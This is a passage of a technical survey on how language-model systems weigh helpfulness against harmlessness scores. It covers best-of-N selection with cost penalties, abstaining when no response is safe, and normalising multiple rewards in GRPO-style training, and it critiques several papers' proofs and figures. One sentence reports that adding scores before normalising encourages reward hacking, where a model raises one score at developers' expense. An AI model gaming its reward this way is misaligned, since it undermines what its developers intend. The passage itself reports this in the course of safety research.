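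On 1,024 test prompts from *BeaverTails*, scored by the Beaver reward and cost models, LARA gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any method that left the language model unchanged. Its responses were more helpful than those from SafeDPO, which trains the model, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF did better overall. Selecting by reward alone gave highly harmful responses, and raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for little gain in harmlessness.

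GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same responses, on a scale from 1 to 10, were almost the same at every value of λ. Across all the methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scores. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, so it can't detect a trade-off between them. They may be right, but their scoring models and the Beaver models were trained on closely related data, so the two pairs of models probably share some errors. Selecting responses with one pair would then raise the other pair's scores without improving the responses. Human ratings at two or three values of λ would help decide between these explanations.

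### How far the guarantee reaches

LARA's limit applies to the average over prompts as well as over responses. If half the prompts are harmless and have an average cost of −10, and the other half are dangerous and have an average cost of 2, the overall average is −4. The system then meets a limit of −4 while giving mostly unsafe answers to dangerous questions. Adding harmless prompts to the calibration set would lower λ and make those answers even less safe.

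The guarantee also covers only the tilted policy, not best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues' derivation doesn't establish their claim that their λ corresponds exactly to the constrained solution for best-of-N. The tilted policy picks at random, with better responses more likely, while best-of-N always returns the top response in the pool. β affects the tilted policy directly, but affects best-of-N only through λ.

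The language model with only eight responses illustrates the gap. With λ = 0.35, the tilted policy has an average cost of zero. Best-of-N with the same λ has an average cost of 0.15 for N = 4, 0.06 for N = 8 and −0.41 for N = 20, so it exceeds the limit for N = 4 and N = 8 but meets it for N = 20. Chittepu and colleagues advise using an N at least as large as the number of responses per prompt in calibration. Their results with N = 20 stayed within the limit, which is good evidence for that setting.

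They also prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct one with enough prompts and responses per prompt. The bound is too loose to be of much use for 20 responses. If rewards and costs are between −5 and 5, λ is at most 2 and β = 1, the bound contains a factor of e⁶⁰.

A developer can avoid the gap by calibrating best-of-N directly. Binary search works here too, because raising λ either leaves the selected response in a pool unchanged or replaces it with one that has a lower cost. The developer runs best-of-N on the calibration pools, computes the average cost of the selected responses, and searches for the smallest λ that meets the limit. The search could instead target the share of unsafe selections, although that share may not fall smoothly. It could also treat harmless and dangerous prompts separately.

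### A penalty that stops at the boundary

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a penalty that applies only to the part of the cost above a limit d:

score = reward − λ × max(0, cost − d).

In the pool of eight with d = 0, this rule selects A for λ below 0.21 and B for every larger value. The ordinary weighted score switches to D and then to the refusal as λ grows, because it still favors lower costs among responses that are already safe. The new penalty is zero for B, D and H, so the rule selects the one with the highest reward among them. With a very large λ, the rule gives the same result as a filter whenever a safe response exists.

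Let R be the largest absolute value a reward can have. The paper claims that if at least one response in a pool has a cost of d or below and λ is at least R/ε, the selected response has a cost no higher than d + ε. The proof assumes that the safe response has a reward of at least zero, which needn't be true. For example, a pool might contain only A and H, with d = 0, ε = 2.3 and λ = 1.5. R/ε is then 1.35, so λ is large enough, but A is selected because it scores −0.5 and H scores −1.9, even though A's cost of 2.4 is above the permitted 2.3. Doubling the required λ to 2R/ε repairs the proof.

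The repaired argument works equally well for reward − λ × cost, so the paper is wrong to say that a fixed multiplier in the Safe RLHF style can't give such a guarantee. The advantage of the new penalty is instead that a large λ doesn't push the system towards refusals. Both guarantees concern the cost score, so neither protects against a response that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

To test the rule, the researchers sampled 10 responses to each of 80 prompts from two language models, one trained with their own method and one with Safe RLHF. They applied the same formula to both sets of pools, and a human expert judged the selected responses.

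| Language model | Safe | Helpful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiable Safe RLHF, best of 10 | 76 of 80 | 73 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
| Safe RLHF, best of 10 | 49 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 44 of 80 |

The difference in safety, 95 percent against 61, is weak evidence about the selection rule because the pools came from different models. Another experiment in the paper suggests that selection contributed almost nothing. When each model gave a single response per prompt, human evaluators judged 93.6 percent of the first model's responses safe and 64.0 percent of the second's. The two experiments may have used different prompts, and with 80 prompts the second model's 61 percent has a standard error of more than 5 points. Even so, choosing among ten responses should have helped a model whose responses are safe 64 percent of the time, unless its responses to a given prompt are nearly all safe or nearly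 all unsafe, or the cost model often fails to distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. Comparing several rules on the same pools would have been more informative.

### When the correlation should change the rule

The reward–cost correlation affects how much reward is lost when a filter selects the best safe response instead of the best response overall. The table gives the normal model's estimates of this loss for pools of 16, in standard deviations of reward.

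| Share of responses that are unsafe | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 1.03 |

If ρ is near zero and most responses are safe, a filter gives up little reward, and there is little reason to use anything more complicated. If ρ is negative, the filter seldom changes the choice but is still worth keeping as a check. When all the responses are safe, a weighted score gives up helpfulness for small differences in cost that may only be noise, whereas a filter leaves the ranking by reward unchanged.

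If ρ is strongly positive, the filter often rejects the most helpful response, and the one it selects instead tends to be close to the boundary. With ρ = 0.6 and 10 percent of responses unsafe, the selected response is on average about 0.8 standard deviations of cost below the boundary, compared with 1.5 when ρ is zero. Small errors in the cost model then matter more, so a margin of safety is worth giving up some helpfulness for.

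A developer can create a margin by lowering the limit or by ranking the responses that pass with a weighted score. In the pool of eight, a limit of −1 selects D instead of B, and so does a limit of zero followed by a weighted score with λ = 1. Either change lowers the reward by 1.1 points and, by the cost model's estimate, cuts the chance of an unsafe label from 35 to 12 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the possible harm, which a correlation doesn't measure. For example, a question about a dose of medicine calls for a larger margin than one about baking time.

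The share of unsafe responses matters as much as ρ. In the table, raising that share from 10 to 50 percent at ρ = 0 lowers the reward slightly more than raising ρ from 0 to 0.6 at 10 percent unsafe.

### When no response is acceptable

If 90 percent of the responses to a prompt are unsafe, 19 percent of pools of 16 contain no safe response. A filter returns nothing from such a pool, but a weighted score still selects a response. Suppose the pool of eight contained only its unsafe responses, A, C, E and G. With λ above 5, both the ordinary weighted score and the penalty above a limit would select G, which is neither helpful (its reward is −0.8) nor safe (its cost is 0.5).

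The system can instead decline to answer, pass the question to a person, or sample again. A simple way to decline is to add a prewritten refusal to every pool, which guarantees that each pool has at least one safe response. With a filter, the system would choose the refusal only if every other safe response had a lower reward.

Sampling a second batch of 16 responses reduces the share of prompts without a safe response from 19 to 3 percent, but it also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every response to a prompt is unsafe, and the filter wrongly passes 2 percent of them. The filter will pass at least one unsafe response 28 percent of the time with one batch of 16, and 73 percent of the time with four batches. A system that keeps sampling until a response passes will eventually return an unsafe answer for such a prompt.

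Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address both halves of the problem. Because ordinary comparisons give reward scores no zero point, they let the annotator reject all the responses, and give rejection a fixed reward of zero:

P(annotator chooses response i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + sum of exp(R) over all the responses).

A positive reward now means that the annotator would rather have the response than no response. The system samples in batches and stops as soon as a response scores above a threshold. If none does, it can abstain.

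The threshold t rises with the number of samples N. Let F(t) be the share of rewards at or below t on hard prompts, where almost no response is acceptable. Rho and Lee choose t so that

F(t)^N = F(0).

The best of N responses to a hard prompt is then no more likely to pass than a single response is with a threshold of zero. In their experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for 4 samples and 0.75 for 32.

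Rho and Lee tested the method on a 270-million-parameter language model that continued film reviews, and counted a continuation as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive. On 1,000 prompts, ordinary best-of-N wrongly accepted 104 responses with one sample and 210 with 32. Two batches of 16 with the rising threshold reduced the number to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Rho and Lee report that 88 percent of accepted responses were good with 32 samples, but this doesn't fit the counts, because 210 mistakes would then imply 1,750 accepted responses from 1,000 prompts. The direction of the result is plausible, but it comes from a small test of sentiment, and a safety filter would need its own calibration.

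### Combining the scores during training

Developers who train on both scores also have to decide how to combine them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of the response.

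With two scores, there are two ways to do this. Adding first gives

advantage = (S − mean of S) / (standard deviation of S), with S = reward − λ × cost.

Normalising first gives

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / (standard deviation of reward) − λ × (cost − mean cost) / (standard deviation of cost).

*GDPO* (2026) proposed the second version, which is a different method from GD²PO. The method then normalises again over the whole training batch, as *Decomposer* (2026) describes.

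The choice matters in the pool of eight. With λ = 1, adding first gives D the highest advantage, and normalising first gives it to B. The costs in this pool have a standard deviation of 2.18 and the rewards 1.62, so normalising first has the same effect on the order as lowering λ from 1 to 0.74, which is below the breakpoint between B and D. In general, it replaces λ with

λ × (standard deviation of reward) / (standard deviation of cost),

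which differs from prompt to prompt.

Adding the scores before normalising them lets the one with the wider spread dominate. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports this bias towards high-variance rewards and warns that it encourages reward hacking, in which a model raises one score at the expense of what developers want. In *Two is better than one* (2026), one reward came from voting among answers and the other from the model's confidence. When the researchers added them before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the training updates by about a factor of ten, and accuracy fell.

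Adding the rewards before normalising also loses information about how much better a response is. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response earns both rewards and the other earns neither, the totals are 2 and 0, and the advantages are 1 and −1. If the first response earns only one reward, the totals are 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same. Normalising each reward before adding gives advantages of 2 and −2 in the first case and 1 and −1 in the second.

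*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that when scores are added before being normalised, responses with equal weighted totals always receive equal advantages. It argues that normalising first preserves more information about trade-offs. Within a single group, though, normalising first also ranks responses by a weighted total, just with different weights, so two unlike responses can still tie.

Normalising first has a more serious drawback for safety. In a group where every response is safe, the cost scores may differ by only a few hundredths of a point. Dividing by their standard deviation makes these differences count as much as the gap between a refusal and instructions for a weapon in another group. Like ranks, normalised cost scores don't show how far a response is from the safety boundary.

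ρ also has a different effect under each method. If λ is 1, the difference between the two normalised scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2ρ), which is 1.61 for ρ = −0.3 and 0.89 for ρ = 0.6. Normalising first therefore produces smaller updates on prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Adding first rescales every group to the same spread and removes this difference. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the two approaches for rewards and costs when λ itself changes during training, because the choice affects whether raising λ has the intended effect on the model's behavior.

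Normalising first has had mixed results. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) cites an average accuracy of 32.81 percent for GDPO and 30.18 percent for GRPO on a software function-calling benchmark, a modest gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes trying four versions on a five-part reward and concludes that the method was wrong for that setting. Normalising over a whole batch instead of each group would avoid magnifying trivial differences in cost, as long as the batch also contains prompts with large differences. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* normalises over the batch and adds a correction for the correlation between rewards, which GRPO and GDPO leave out.
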